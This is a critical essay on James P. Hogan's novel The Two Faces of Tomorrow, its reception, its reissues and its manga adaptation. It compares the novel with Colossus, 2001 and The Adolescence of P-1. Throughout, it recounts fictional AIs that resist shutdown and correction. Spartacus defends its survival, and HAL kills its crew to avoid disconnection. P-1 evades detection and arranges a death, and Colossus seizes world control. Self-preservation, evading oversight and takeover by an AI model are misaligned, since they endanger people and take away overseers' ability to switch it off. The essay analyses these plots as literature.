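# The Reception of James P. Hogan's The Two Faces of Tomorrow and Its Place among Novels about AI

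## The novel, its author and its experiment

*The Two Faces of Tomorrow* is a science fiction novel by the British writer James P. Hogan, published in June 1979. It is set in the middle of the twenty-first century, when a computer network runs much of the world's affairs. The network's designers want to make it more intelligent, but nobody knows whether people could still switch it off afterwards. So scientists put a smaller intelligent machine in charge of a space station, give it an instinct to survive, and attack it to see what happens. The book has a reputation as an unusually technical and sympathetic treatment of artificial intelligence.

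Hogan (1941–2010) worked with computers, first as an engineer and then as a salesman. According to Penguin Random House's *James P. Hogan*, a publisher's biography, he studied engineering at the Royal Aircraft Establishment in Farnborough and specialised in electronics and digital systems. He then sold computer systems around Europe for Honeywell and for the American minicomputer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). His first novel, *Inherit the Stars*, won him an office bet that began when he complained about the ending of the film *2001*. It appeared in 1977, the year he moved to the United States to work in sales training for DEC. In Strange Horizons' *James P. Hogan*, a 2003 profile, he listed his conditions for leaving his job as selling five books, each with a higher sales peak than the last, and having enough cash to live on for a year. He left DEC at the end of 1979, so *The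 Two Faces of Tomorrow* dates from his last years in the computer business.

Hogan said in an interview that Grossberg published in *The Hogan interview, part 2* (2023) that every science fiction writer has to write a time-travel story and an artificial-intelligence book, and that *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* was his AI book. He also said that in real science fiction, the science has to be a necessary ingredient. Hogan, whose own customers had been physicists, chemists and astronomers, complained that a lot of science fiction caricatured scientists and was written by people who had never watched real ones tackle a problem.

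### The story

The novel takes place in the 2040s, when a computer network called TITAN has helped to end hunger and bring about world peace. Then TITAN receives a demolition job on the Moon. According to a reviewer on the novel's page at LibraryThing, a site where readers catalogue and review their books, the computer makes connections that its programmers never foresaw and arrives at a solution that is logical but not reasonable, nearly killing people. The computer carries out the job as stated, without malfunctioning, but the instructions leave out everything a human engineer would take for granted.

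Raymond Dyer, a computer scientist with an interest in psychology, wants to fix the fault by giving TITAN common sense. This is more worrying than the fault itself, because a network able to recognise an unreasonable plan would be much closer to a mind, and it might become aware of itself and develop goals that people obstruct. By then it would be running most of what civilisation depends on, and people might be unable to shut it down. Dyer debates the matter with his colleagues and with Laura Fenning, with whom he falls in love, and Hogan uses their arguments to present the case for and against a world run by computers. One LibraryThing reader counted 106 pages before Dyer even thinks of the experiment. He then has to win over the Pentagon and the White House, which he does by careful reasoning.

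The experiment takes scientists and soldiers to Janus, a newly completed space station far from Earth. Spartacus, the test machine, runs the station and has a large supply of ingenious repair drones that let it act on its surroundings. When the humans provoke it, it defends itself more and more effectively. General Mark Linsay ignores Dyer's advice on how to meet one of its attacks, and Dyer turns out to be right. Linsay's final assault goes better and saves lives, but it does not stop Spartacus.

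The only remaining option is a nuclear device aboard the station. Before anyone sets it off, Spartacus comes to see the humans as fellow intelligences. The military decides to believe the scientists' account of what has happened in the machine, and the detonation is called off, at least for the time being. The book ends with the prospect of an even better future than the one TITAN had already brought about.

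### Frying an egg

Dyer's work on common sense uses a prototype program, FISE, which learns through Hector, a character in a simulated world. In one scene Hector tries to fry an egg. A LibraryThing reader who disliked much of the book loved this scene for its humour and for showing the difference between intelligence and common sense.

The task is well chosen because a child can manage it, yet people rarely spell out what it involves. In a made-up example of such a lesson, the teacher asks for a fried egg. The program defines frying as heating food in a pan, so it puts an egg in a pan, still in its shell, and lights the stove. The teacher adds a rule that the shell must be broken first. The program breaks it immediately, where it stands, and the egg lands on the floor. When the teacher tells it to break the egg over the pan, the program drops the shell in too. After one more correction, it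 produces a decent fried egg but leaves the burner on all night, because the teacher asked only for the egg.

Each plan in that sequence follows logically from the goal and the facts the program has. But the program lacks what another LibraryThing reader, in notes from 1991, calls the "unspoken constraints" on which solutions are acceptable. A teacher can supply these one at a time, but each new rule prevents only the blunder that prompted it, and there are very many possible blunders. A person who knows to keep the egg off the floor also knows, without being given a rule about it, not to burn the kitchen chairs for heat.

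The accident on the Moon is the same mistake with lives at stake. TITAN had no simulated world to practice in. The programmers use Hector because a bad plan in a simulated kitchen hurts nobody, and they can correct it and run the lesson again.

### Danger without malice

A reviewer on SFBook's page for *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* takes the novel's premise to be a familiar argument for fearing intelligent machines. The argument is that anything that deserves to be called intelligent will probably be self-aware, and that self-awareness will probably bring a survival instinct. That instinct could easily lead a machine to remove threats, including people, who can switch it off.

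Each link in that chain is open to doubt, including the step from self-awareness to a wish to go on existing. Animals have that wish because evolution favoured those that had it, but computers have no such ancestry. Hogan's other argument assumes much less, and the 1991 notes on LibraryThing set it out well. A machine can menace people without being aware of them. It needs only a drive and the ability to try things and notice what works. If it finds by experiment that an act serves the drive, it will keep doing it, whatever the effect on anyone else.

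Suppose a machine has a drive to keep its power supply steady. It tries various things, and when it seals a set of doors, the power interruptions stop. A technician doing maintenance had been causing them and is now trapped behind the doors with an hour's air. The machine doesn't know this, or even that technicians exist. It has learned that sealed doors go with steady power, so it will seal them again the next time the power dips.

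This would look like aggression from outside, and the same reader remarks that it might as well be for the people subjected to it. The cause could be curiosity, an instinct, or a programmed feature that has grown into an obsession. Hogan also makes the machine's existence very unlike a human's. It is not in any one place, and its senses are distributed and differ in kind from human senses. Such a being might take a long time to work out that the small moving objects inside it have minds.

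This second argument is better because it does not require the machine to be self-aware or hostile. It also describes a danger that is harder to spot, since an engineer who searched the machine for ill will would find none.

Hogan's ending also depends on the argument that Spartacus is dangerous because it does not know what people are. If that is true, finding out might make it safe, and this is how the plot resolves. But a machine that discovers technicians behind its power cuts could just as well attack them. Recognizing another mind helps only if the machine also has some regard for it, and neither a survival instinct nor a talent for experiment obviously produces that regard. Hogan prepares readers for the ending earlier in the book, when Hector, whose program is a forerunner of Spartacus, protects his simulated dog. That is fair plotting for a thriller, but a weak reason to expect a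 real machine to behave the same way.

### What Hogan owed to Marvin Minsky

In 1991 notes on LibraryThing, a reader reports that Hogan acknowledged Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The reader also compares the explanation of TITAN to Minsky's *The Society of Mind* (1986), which describes a mind as a crowd of small processes, none of them intelligent on its own. Hogan cannot have drawn on that book, which came out seven years after the novel, but he could have met the theory earlier, because Minsky had been working on it through the 1970s. The reader's passing remark is slight evidence, and it leaves open what, if anything, Minsky contributed beyond his published ideas.

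The firm evidence that Minsky helped Hogan concerns a different book, *Realtime Interrupt*, Hogan's 1995 novel about virtual reality. In Prometheus' *A Sure Bet* (1995), an interview for a libertarian science fiction newsletter, Hogan said that Minsky "helped out a lot" with the novel and appears in it as himself in thanks. *Classic James P. Hogan Interview* (Truesdale, 1993) describes Minsky pacing his living room in excitement at Hogan's scheme for connecting virtual reality to a human user. All of this concerns the 1990s, and readers could easily assume too much from it about the two men's relationship in 1979.

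In the novel, strict logic causes the trouble on the Moon. Hogan returned to the subject of common sense in *Mind Matters*, a non-fiction book about AI, and there, at least, he cited Minsky directly. In a review, Van Cleave (1998) picks out a passage where Hogan paraphrases Minsky as saying that programmers can give a machine inconsistent or defective logic, and probably have to if they want it to be smart.

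### The test on Janus

The test is sensibly designed, and Hogan's planners consider the danger before building the system that poses it.

The experiment takes place far from Earth in case the machine turns out to be uncontrollable, but the site also has to resemble Earth closely enough for the result to be meaningful. The synopsis of Dark Horse's manga version of *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* describes the station as "a world in miniature". Janus is meant to serve as one, with Spartacus running it much as an upgraded TITAN would run the planet. It is a test environment for Spartacus, as the simulated kitchen was for Hector, except that Janus has real people inside.

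The planners then build in the survival instinct on purpose. They could have switched on an ordinary version of the upgrade and waited to see whether an instinct emerged, but a year or two without incident would have proved very little. By installing the instinct, they accept most of the pessimists' argument and test only its last step, whether people can stop a machine with a survival instinct.

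This design makes one outcome more informative than the other. If the crew can shut down Spartacus, they have some grounds for thinking that they could shut down a milder machine, though TITAN would have the resources of a planet rather than those of one station. If they cannot, they have learned that a machine with a survival instinct is hard to stop, but not whether TITAN would ever develop one.

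Dark Horse describes the provocation as a series of escalating mock attacks, meant to show how the system responds and what it can do. The last resort is to shut down the system and destroy the station.

Several of the planners' assumptions prove wrong. They expect too little of Spartacus. In the publisher's blurb on LibraryThing, Dyer foresees no serious problems, then finds that he has built in more initiative than he realised. The reader of 1991 was exasperated by how conservative the forecasts were, and asked, "Don't these guys read sf?" The mistake is odd because the planners designed the whole exercise around a worst case. Their plan to escalate in stages also assumes that the humans set the pace and can stop after any round, but Spartacus learns from each round and soon launches attacks of its own.

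Force then fails too, since Linsay's assault protects people but does not subdue the machine. The bomb remains, but it is a poor substitute for an off switch, because somebody must be willing to use it despite any loss of life, and must do so before the machine escapes the station. Dark Horse plays up the possibility of escape by suggesting that Spartacus might carry the fight to Earth.

The planners also assume that the instinct they installed will permanently determine how Spartacus behaves towards them. They do not allow for the machine learning what they are. Everybody is saved because this particular machine chooses to stop fighting once it understands who is attacking it. The Pentagon still has no answer it can use, since nobody on Janus has found a way to switch Spartacus off short of blowing up the station.

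## How it compares with Colossus, 2001 and The Adolescence of P-1

By 1979, science fiction already had several computers that people could not easily switch off. Three are especially close to Spartacus. Colossus, in D. F. Jones's *Colossus* (1966), commands a nuclear arsenal. HAL runs the spaceship in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), a film by Stanley Kubrick and a novel by Arthur C. Clarke. P-1, in Thomas J. Ryan's *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), is a student's program that spreads from computer to computer across North America.

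| | Colossus | HAL | P-1 | Spartacus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How it comes to think | Learns once it is running, then links with a Soviet computer | The film offers little explanation | Rewrites itself as it spreads | Experts supply its programs, and it learns by solving problems they set |
| What it wants | Peace, under its own rule | To complete the mission and stay switched on | Storage and secrecy, later survival | To survive |
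| Why it becomes dangerous | It controls the missiles | Its orders conflict | People threaten to delete it | It does not know what people are |
| What its makers did beforehand | Forbin had misgivings | They trusted it to be infallible | Gregory told it to delete itself if necessary | They tested it on an isolated station |
| How the story ends | It rules the world | An astronaut disconnects it | It survives an army attack | It cooperates with the crew |

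### Colossus

Jones set *Colossus* in the second half of the twenty-second century. Dellinger (2019) recounts in *The Colossus Trilogy by D. F. Jones* that Charles Forbin designs a computer to respond automatically to a nuclear attack on the United States of North America. Forbin has misgivings, but the president is eager to activate it. When a colleague suggests banning scientists from reading *Frankenstein*, Forbin replies that everybody else should be required to read it.

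The Soviet Union then activates a similar computer, Guardian. Forbin's team tries and fails to stop the two machines from linking up, or at least to slow them down. Because the combined machine controls the world's nuclear weapons, it also controls world politics.

In the 1970 film version, *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, the computer starts learning as soon as it comes online. Science Fiction Filmsite's *Promise of Science* describes how Colossus and a second computer use mathematics to work out a common language, then conclude that the world cannot be safe and peaceful while people control it. Colossus is still doing its job of preventing nuclear war. It is dangerous because its makers gave it both that goal and the means to impose it on everybody.

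Dellinger's plot summary includes no trial run. Weapons designers also have a particular reason to leave out a convenient off switch, because an enemy could use it just before attacking.

Resistance begins only after the takeover. Forbin, under house arrest, persuades Colossus that humans need regular sex, so it allows visits from a fellow scientist, Cleo Markham, who carries messages to the saboteurs outside. Colossus executes the saboteurs it catches and vaporizes Los Angeles. Forbin rejects its prediction that he will come "to respect and love" it.

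Jones's sequels complicate this bleak ending. In *The Fall of Colossus* (1974), a sect worships the computer, which experiments on people to learn about emotion. One experiment tests whether an artist will die trying to save the *Mona Lisa*, and he does. Following advice from Mars, rebels strip Colossus of its memory, then learn that it had been preparing to defend Earth against the Martians. By the end of *Colossus and the Crab* (1977), it is humanity's guardian.

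### HAL's conflicting orders

HAL talks, reads lips and runs a ship whose astronauts do not know the true purpose of their mission. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Minsky, Marvin*, Minsky advised Kubrick on whether a talking, sentient computer would be plausible by 2001. Donald Byrd, who compared several fictional computers in the magazine Byte (1981), did not object that the story leaves HAL's workings unexplained, but he thought the year 2001 was much too early for such a machine. He quoted the AI scholar Margaret Boden, who observed that audiences marvel at HAL's lip-reading and take its ordinary conversation for granted, although conversation requires extraordinarily complex abilities.

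In *Artificial Intelligence*, an essay on AI in myth and fiction, Beall explains that HAL's murders follow from a clash between two instructions. HAL's general duty is to relay information accurately, but its orders for this mission are to hide the real purpose from the astronauts. It cannot fully satisfy both while the astronauts are alive and asking questions. If they are dead, it has nobody left to deceive, so it decides to kill them before relaying the information.

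Beall thinks HAL was probably right that this was the only way to meet both requirements. That seems too generous, since HAL could have said it wasn't free to discuss the subject. That answer would have revealed that there was a secret, but not what it was.

Critics also disagree about HAL's state of mind. Franklin (2000), in *Computers in Fiction*, describes a machine "driven psychotic" by the lie in its programming, whereas Science Fiction Filmsite emphasises its will to live and the threat the crew poses to it. The film allows both readings, since the astronauts' plan to disconnect HAL gives it a second reason to kill them.

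Like HAL in *2001*, TITAN endangers people by trying to carry out its orders. A survey team on the Moon asks for the removal of a small ridge a few hundred feet away and expects earth-moving equipment in a few days. TITAN instead bombards the ridge with ore from a mass driver, a giant machine for launching cargo into orbit, and finishes in about twenty-one minutes. The team nearly dies because its request left too much out, whereas HAL kills astronauts because two of its instructions conflict.

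HAL's designers meant it to be infallible, and its users trust it as if it were. After HAL kills everyone else on board, the astronaut Dave Bowman disconnects it piece by piece. HAL is the only one of the four machines that people manage to switch off for good within its own story.

### The ending of 2001 and an office bet

Hogan's first novel came from an office bet about the part of *2001* that follows HAL's disconnection. He told Strange Horizons he had loved the technical details and the idea of a scientific mystery on the Moon, but could not understand the ending, with its "babies in bubbles and old men dropping teacups". In the Libertarian Futurist Society's article about the bet, he says he had been looking forward to the solution and got "mystical symbolism" instead.

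Hogan complained about *2001* at his London office the next morning. To shut him up, somebody told him to write a story that made more sense, and his colleagues bet him five pounds each that he could not get one published. He collected fifty pounds, on top of the publisher's advance. The novel, *Inherit the Stars*, also begins with a mystery on the Moon, a 50,000-year-old body in a spacesuit, but this time scientists work out where it came from.

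Years later, Hogan had dinner with Clarke in Boston and asked him what the ending of *2001* meant. Hogan told Prometheus that Clarke replied, "I haven't the faintest idea", and said he had walked away while Kubrick and others shouted at each other about it. In the introduction to a later omnibus of his own novels, Hogan wrote that Clarke conceded that *Inherit the Stars* had the more sensible ending, but added that *2001* had made more money. Clarke could have said both, but the first reply was probably a joke, because his novel explains the ending fairly plainly.

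Hogan complained about the ending, and he does not mention HAL when he tells these stories. They explain why he became a novelist, but they are not evidence that he wrote Spartacus in response to HAL.

Minsky is a firmer connection between the two works. Two years after *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* appeared, Byrd reported that Hogan acknowledged Minsky's help with the novel, which supports the LibraryThing reader's later recollection. Neither Byrd nor the reader mentions any discussion of HAL.

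### P-1 and its built-in drives

Ryan's novel begins in 1974 at the University of Waterloo in Ontario, where an undergraduate, Gregory Burgess, becomes obsessed with taking over the university's IBM mainframe. He borrows a technique from a magazine article about teaching matchboxes to play tic-tac-toe. Each matchbox represents a position in the game and contains beads in a different colour for each possible move. The player draws a bead at random and makes that move. After a loss, the player removes beads of the colours that led to it, and after a win adds more of the winning colours. Bad moves become rarer until the boxes stop losing, although nobody has supplied a strategy.

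Gregory applies the same principle of reward and punishment to breaking into computers. In Ryan's description, which Byrd quotes, the program has to learn to acquire as much storage on other machines as it can without interrupting their normal work. A secondary goal is "the avoidance of detection". If necessary, it must delete itself entirely for the sake of the host computer. One component works out what a block of code does, and another writes new code for a required purpose, which Ryan calls "creativity".

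Gregory gives P-1 something like hunger and something like fear, a comparison P-1 later draws itself, rather than programming in a survival instinct. He also tells it to sacrifice itself when the host needs it to. P-1 does not follow that last instruction for long. Within two days it controls 114 systems, and when Gregory loads a routine to destroy it, the routine fails. P-1 eventually tells him, "Gregory, I don't want to die," as quoted in *Cybersecurity Canon Candidate Book Review* (2018), a review by the security company Palo Alto Networks.

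Ryan's novel anticipates part of Hogan's idea by two years. Its program protects itself by hiding, and its drive for more storage gives it a reason to stay in existence. But its self-preservation is a by-product, whereas Hogan's scientists install a survival instinct on purpose. Byrd lists many resemblances between the books without suggesting that Hogan borrowed from Ryan.

About three years after its release, P-1 tracks Gregory down because it needs human help to build a safer home, a new kind of memory large enough to hold the whole program in one place. SF Potpourri's *1977 near-future thriller still relevant in 2014* (2014) describes how its demands grow from a modest computer to the world's largest, and from safety to murder. P-1 compiles profiles of the people it deals with and decides that Burke, a Navy investigator, is dangerous. It alters a flight controller's screen, and Burke's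 plane crashes.

The army eventually attacks the underground complex where P-1 is running. P-1 has planted explosives there to defend itself, but Gregory's side persuades it to let the soldiers in and spare lives. The soldiers then kill Gregory, and P-1 blows up the building. Months later, a terminal at Waterloo prints a message in pig Latin, showing that P-1 has survived.

Byrd found P-1's education wildly improbable. P-1 has no teacher after its first days, yet it learns to converse like a native English speaker. It reads Shakespeare, Conan Doyle and three daily newspapers through the computers that typeset them. Byrd estimated that P-1 had perhaps 250 times the power of the largest real computer, and argued that this would barely help. To play perfect chess by examining every possible game, a supercomputer of the day would have needed at least 10<sup>105</sup> years, and dividing that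 by 250 makes no practical difference. He concluded that intelligence needed better methods, and did not believe that P-1 could reach even a third-grader's understanding of English, with or without a teacher.

That last judgement has aged badly, because large language models have since become fluent mainly by training on enormous amounts of text, roughly as Ryan imagined. Byrd's doubts about the equipment have held up better. P-1's 20,195 computers have 5,805 megabytes of storage between them, less than a cheap memory card holds today.

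### What Spartacus does differently

Byrd thought Spartacus far more realistic because experts build it and give it increasingly difficult problems. Its programs resemble FISE, which Byrd took to be a descendant of SHRDLU, a real program by Terry Winograd. SHRDLU could discuss and rearrange blocks on an imaginary tabletop, and FISE has Hector's house instead. Even after its training, Spartacus has limited knowledge of the world and, as far as Byrd could tell, no human language.

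Spartacus still gets beyond its makers' control quickly. Byrd notes that its supervisory program can reverse the order of its original priorities and does so within 20 hours. The first attack merely switches off one of Spartacus's main processors, and it solves that problem.

In an excerpt on the website of the novel's publisher, Baen, a scientist named Krantz explains how the planners will decide who has won. Spartacus wins if the crew can deactivate it only by means that nobody could use on Earth, in which case there can be "no question of our risking anything similar with TITAN". If Spartacus cannot force the crew to use such means, Krantz says, people are probably safe for quite a few years. Krantz adds that having to make Janus uninhabitable would be a very dismal result.

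By this rule, Spartacus wins. The planners had counted on knocking out its power source, but it arranges for the humans to die too if they try. Colossus uses its missiles for much the same purpose, and P-1 uses its explosives. Each machine deters attack by putting human lives at risk, so the people who want to switch it off have to decide how many others they are prepared to lose.

Hogan then gives both sides a reason to stop fighting. The battle has damaged Janus so badly that it will be destroyed unless they cooperate. In Dark Horse's *The Two Faces of Tomorrow #12 (of 13)*, an instalment of the manga version, Dyer similarly has to keep the station from splitting in two and persuade Spartacus to help, with a nuclear strike twenty-eight minutes away.

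Byrd called the novel's solution a deus ex machina, and it is convenient. But it also makes the peace easier to believe, because a machine with a survival instinct has a selfish reason to save the station it runs on. Spartacus can see that it needs people's help without caring about them. That is a weaker basis for trusting TITAN, which might not always need their help, and Krantz's rule would still forbid the upgrade.

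### Foreseeing the danger

None of the three earlier stories has a test like the one on Janus, though some of their characters anticipate trouble. Forbin has doubts about Colossus before anyone activates it, but his doubts lead to no experiment. Gregory writes a self-deletion rule into P-1, but he tests it on other people's computers. He tries to destroy the program after two days.

A more serious counterexample is Frank Herbert's *Destination: Void* (1966), which SF Encyclopedia's *Computers* lists among stories of machines that become almost godlike. In the novel, an attempt to create an artificial consciousness on Earth has ended in disaster, so the planners move the work to a spaceship, far from anyone it might hurt. They order a crew member to destroy the ship if the new mind proves dangerous. Hogan was not the first to combine an isolated site, a deliberate experiment and a last-resort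 means of destroying the machine.

Herbert's planners want to produce a conscious machine and take precautions in case they succeed too well, but Hogan's experiment is meant to find out whether people can still switch one off. *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* is the only novel compared here in which that is the purpose of the test.

### Neither villain nor friend

Sympathetic machines were also an old idea by 1979. SF Encyclopedia traces them back at least to John W. Campbell's "The Machine" (1935), in which a benevolent intelligence leaves humanity so that people will not stagnate by depending on it. In Keith Laumer's first story about the Bolos, a series of intelligent tanks, the machine is both narrator and hero. Beall dates that story to 1960.

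Two novels gave friendly machines a larger part. Mike, the lunar colony's central computer in Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), helps lead a revolution against Earth, and Franklin considers it perhaps the most sympathetic fictional computer of its period. In David Gerrold's *When HARLIE Was One* (1972), the self-aware computer HARLIE tries to understand irrational humans while its owners consider shutting it down to save money. As Novotny (2019) explains in *When Harlie Was One by David Gerrold*, HARLIE turns out to have been manipulating everyone, and the invention that saves it is useful mainly to HARLIE.

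Spartacus is neither an enemy nor a companion when the experiment begins. This has a precedent in Murray Leinster's "A Logic Named Joe" (1946), in which a household computer named Joe means no harm but starts answering every question people ask, including how to commit a perfect murder. The hero ends the trouble by finding Joe and unplugging it, so unlike Spartacus, Joe never has to learn what people are.

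P-1 is a closer match. It begins with no apparent knowledge of people and comes to know them very well. Kirkus Reviews (1977) found its character "outrageously fetching", and a blurb in Open Library's catalogue calls it the most charming and frightening literary "child" since Heinlein's Mike. Knowing people makes P-1 more dangerous when it uses what it has learned about Burke to decide that he should die, and more merciful when it lets the soldiers into the complex to save lives.

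Hogan ties understanding to mercy much more closely, since Spartacus stops fighting once it grasps that its opponents have minds. Dark Horse's *The Two Faces of Tomorrow #11 (of 13)* describes Spartacus and Dyer each questioning the other's nature and motives. Fiction before 1979 already had machines that studied people and machines that liked them. More unusually, Hogan made the discovery of other minds the turning point of the war, and gave it to a machine that, unlike HAL, Mike or P-1, cannot simply talk to the people it is fighting.

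## Reviews, reissues and standing from 1979 to 2026

Author Wars, an online bibliography, lists three early reviews of *The Two Faces of Tomorrow*. Baird Searles reviewed it in the August 1979 issue of *Isaac Asimov's Science Fiction Magazine*, two months after publication, and Steve Brown reviewed it in the fall 1979 issue of *Thrust*, a fanzine. David Pettus's review ran in January 1980 in *Fan Plus*, a 32-page fanzine that, according to Author Wars, he published himself. The listings don't include the reviewers' opinions. In a 1981 article in *Byte*, Donald Byrd admired the science but complained about the ending.

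The trade magazine Locus polls its readers on the best books of each year. The Science Fiction Awards Database's *Locus Awards 1980* lists Hogan's novel twenty-second of twenty-five science fiction novels, and the blog Dreaming About Other Worlds gives it the same rank. John Varley's *Titan* won. Kevin O'Donnell's *Mayflies*, which like Hogan's novel is about a computer, came eighteenth. Hogan also placed twelfth of fifteen in the novella category with "Silver Shoes for a Princess".

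Twenty-second place was a decent result. Most of the year's novels did not make the list, and Larry Niven's *The Ringworld Engineers* came two places lower. But a book that readers thought a landmark would have placed higher. A retrospective on the 1980 awards at Reactor, an online science fiction magazine, names the novel only in a list of Locus nominees it had not already mentioned.

### What readers thought

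Everything in this part is amateur opinion from people who chose to write about the book. It is still useful because the same few complaints recur over forty years.

In January 1984 a reader who usually enjoyed Hogan rated the novel 6.5 and objected that a book twice the normal length ought to have twice as much story. The reader said that the first 200 pages were talk about the theory of intelligent computers, that Spartacus then took over in about 20 pages, and that the rest was fighting. The reader wanted more about the takeover.

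The 1991 reader on LibraryThing disagreed about the pace, finding the book fast-moving despite its long speculations about AI. This reader thought the characters adequate but predicted that none would be memorable, and found the action on Janus confusing even with a diagram and a whole chapter on the station's layout.

A review on SFBook dated 1 November 1999 breaks the pattern by praising the characters and criticizing the plot. The reviewer had attacked Hogan's characters in other reviews and was pleasantly surprised to find more depth in these. But the reviewer complained that Hogan opens with a good question, whether people can live safely alongside machine intelligence, and then moves so quickly to a fight against a machine gone bad that he never answers it. The reviewer also tired of watching the humans marvel each time Spartacus made a simple deduction.

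That criticism of the plot is partly fair. The fight shows only whether the crew can switch Spartacus off, so readers who wanted the test to settle the larger question have reason to feel cheated.

Goodreads has the largest collection of opinions on the novel, with 894 ratings that average about 3.9 out of 5. Roughly two-thirds of the raters gave it four or five stars, and only 54 gave it one or two. At least two of the written reviews, including the one that praises the fried-egg scene, also appear on LibraryThing, so the two sites agree partly because some people posted on both.

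Readers disagree most about the lectures, which are largely what earned the book its technical reputation. A reviewer in November 2020 wrote that the book in places "reads like an engineer's manual", and another in 2021 thought it would have made a great short story at a third of the length. A reviewer who works in a software research facility found chapters 2 to 7, which describe life in such a facility, tedious, and wondered whether that was because of the job. But a reviewer in February 2012 enjoyed the debates while conceding that they held up the plot, and a 2019 reviewer considered this Hogan's best novel in many ways because it was so much a novel of ideas.

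Readers disagree less about the characters. They lose track of them, and one reader in October 2025 estimated the supporting cast at about 75. A few like Dyer's relationship with Laura, and one reviewer in 2022 thought the characters were well developed, but that is a minority view.

Several readers praised the planners' caution. A Goodreads reviewer wrote in August 2016 that stories of runaway technology usually need somebody stupid or blindly ambitious to cause the trouble. In this novel, the characters discuss the danger in advance and devise a test. Other readers objected to the test. One disliked seeing Spartacus provoked repeatedly, and another thought it odd that people would attack a machine with a survival instinct and then be shocked when it defended itself.

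In February 2016 a reader raised the sharpest objection, asking why nobody tried to teach Spartacus what a human is. Hogan has a partial defence, since Spartacus apparently has no human language, so nobody could tell it, and the planners want to see the worst case. But Dyer's team already knows how to teach a program about a simulated house with a dog in it. The war ends only when Spartacus works out what people are, so teaching it beforehand looks like the simplest precaution, and the planners never test whether it would work.

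Most readers who mention the ending like it, usually because they expected something more clichéd. Others think it comes too easily. One called it "fairy tale happiness", and another, in 2011, thought it was tidy but not a real solution, much as Byrd had thirty years earlier.

### Printings and reissues

Del Rey published the first edition as a 392-page paperback priced at $1.95. Author Wars dates it to June 1979. Open Library's page for *Two Faces of Tomorrow* gives 12 May, but the site also dates two later Del Rey editions to the twelfth of a month, so at least the day is probably a placeholder.

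Author Wars lists Del Rey reprints in November 1980 and December 1982, both priced at $2.50, and later Del Rey copies at $2.95 and $4.95. Three printings in three and a half years suggest that the book sold steadily, though nobody can tell how many copies that means without the print runs. LibraryThing also lists a German edition, number 3593 in the publisher Moewig's science fiction series.

Baen, which had become Hogan's main publisher, reissued the novel in September 1997 as a 464-page paperback. Author Wars gives its price as $6.99. An ebook followed in 2006, and in 2015 Baen combined the novel with *Realtime Interrupt*, Hogan's virtual-reality novel, in a 752-page omnibus called *Cyber Rogues*.

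The omnibus *Cyber Rogues* kept the novel available, but it is weak evidence of any special demand for it, including from new interest in AI. The bibliography in SF Encyclopedia's *Hogan, James P* shows that Baen also paired other Hogan novels at about that time, in *Worlds in Chaos* (2014) and *Prisoners of Tomorrow* (2015). Hogan had died in 2010, and his publisher was repackaging much of his backlist.

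### Hoshino's manga

The story also reached American readers as a comic. Atomic Avenue, a comics marketplace, lists a thirteen-issue black-and-white series that Dark Horse published in 1997 and 1998. Yukinobu Hoshino drew it, and Frederik Schodt and Toren Smith translated his version from Japanese back into English.

Hogan was unusually popular in Japan. Anime News Network's *J.P. Hogan's Thrice Upon a Time Gets Manga by 2001 Nights' Hoshino* (2012) counts the members of Studio Nue, the group behind the animated series *The Super Dimension Fortress Macross*, among his fans. Members of Japan's annual science fiction convention vote for the Seiun Award. SF Encyclopedia's *Seiun Award* shows that they gave the prize for best translated novel to Hogan's *Inherit the Stars* in 1981, *The Genesis Machine* in 1982 and *Entoverse* in 1994, but never to *The Two Faces of Tomorrow*.

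Hoshino's adaptation ran in Kodansha's *Mister Magazine*, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Hoshino Yukinobu*. Its 24 chapters appeared from 28 April 1993 to 27 April 1994, and Kodansha collected them in two volumes, according to the manga database aniSearch. Dark Horse published a single-volume English edition in 2006, which had 576 pages and was priced at $19.95.

Dark Horse advertised that volume as the work of "the award-winning Yukinobu Hoshino". He had won a Seiun in 1992, but for *Yamataika*, a saga in which ancient rivalries split modern Japan. He won another in 2013 for adapting a different Hogan novel, *Inherit the Stars*. The publisher's copy for the first issue sells the book as a machine-takeover story, calling it one of the best "man versus machine" stories ever written and describing mankind's fight for survival, but leaves out how it ends.

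The most substantial critical comment on the manga comes from Jonathan Clements, who writes about Japanese popular culture. In *To the Stars*, Clements (2011) suggests that admirers of Hoshino might treat it as another instalment of *2001 Nights*, Hoshino's linked stories about humanity's slow departure from Earth. He thinks Hogan's near-future tale fits neatly into that history. The title of *2001 Nights* deliberately recalls *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the film whose ending had annoyed Hogan into writing fiction.

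The manga fits the setting of *2001 Nights* well, but its mood less well. Clements describes *2001 Nights* as generally melancholy, with the implication that people as they are now do not belong on other worlds. Hogan's novel ends with people and machines about to build something better together. A reader who takes the manga as an early chapter of Hoshino's history has to assume that this optimism did not last.

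English-language readers rate the manga almost the same as the novel, with its 90 Goodreads ratings also averaging about 3.9. Reviewers praise the heavily researched machinery and the clear account of how a rotating station works, and one enjoyed stopping to predict how Spartacus would respond to each problem. Another argued in 2023 that Hoshino's expressive faces improved on Hogan's stock characters.

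A less satisfied reader in 2020 found the action unclear, wanted more pages for Spartacus, and suspected that characterisation had been lost in translation. Translation probably wasn't the cause, since readers of the English novel had complained about flat characters for decades, and the 1991 reader also had trouble following the fighting on Janus in the original.

### Hogan's name and the reference books

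SF Encyclopedia, the standard reference work, lists *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* but does not discuss it in its Hogan entry, last updated in October 2025. The entry presents the Giants series, which begins with *Inherit the Stars*, as Hogan's best work, and it also discusses *The Genesis Machine*, *Voyage from Yesteryear*, *Code of the Lifemaker* and *Endgame Enigma*. Locus' obituary notice, *James Hogan (1941-2010)*, says that he was best known for the Giants books.

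SF Encyclopedia's thematic entry *Automation* cites Hogan for *Code of the Lifemaker*, his 1983 novel about a civilisation of robots that evolved on Saturn's moon Titan. That novel suits a passage about self-sustaining mechanical life, and citing it need not be a slight to *The Two Faces of Tomorrow*. The encyclopedia's entry on computers in fiction, *Computers*, discusses Colossus and P-1 but not Spartacus. It also omits HAL, so leaving Spartacus out can hardly count as a judgement of importance.

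SF Encyclopedia praises Hogan's "hard-edged sense of how Scientists think" but finds his prose and characters so awkward that the books are at times difficult to read. This criticism covers his work in general, and amateur readers say much the same about *The Two Faces of Tomorrow*. That fault cannot explain why the entry passes over the novel, because *Endgame Enigma* shares it and is included. The critic discusses that book mainly to complain about it.

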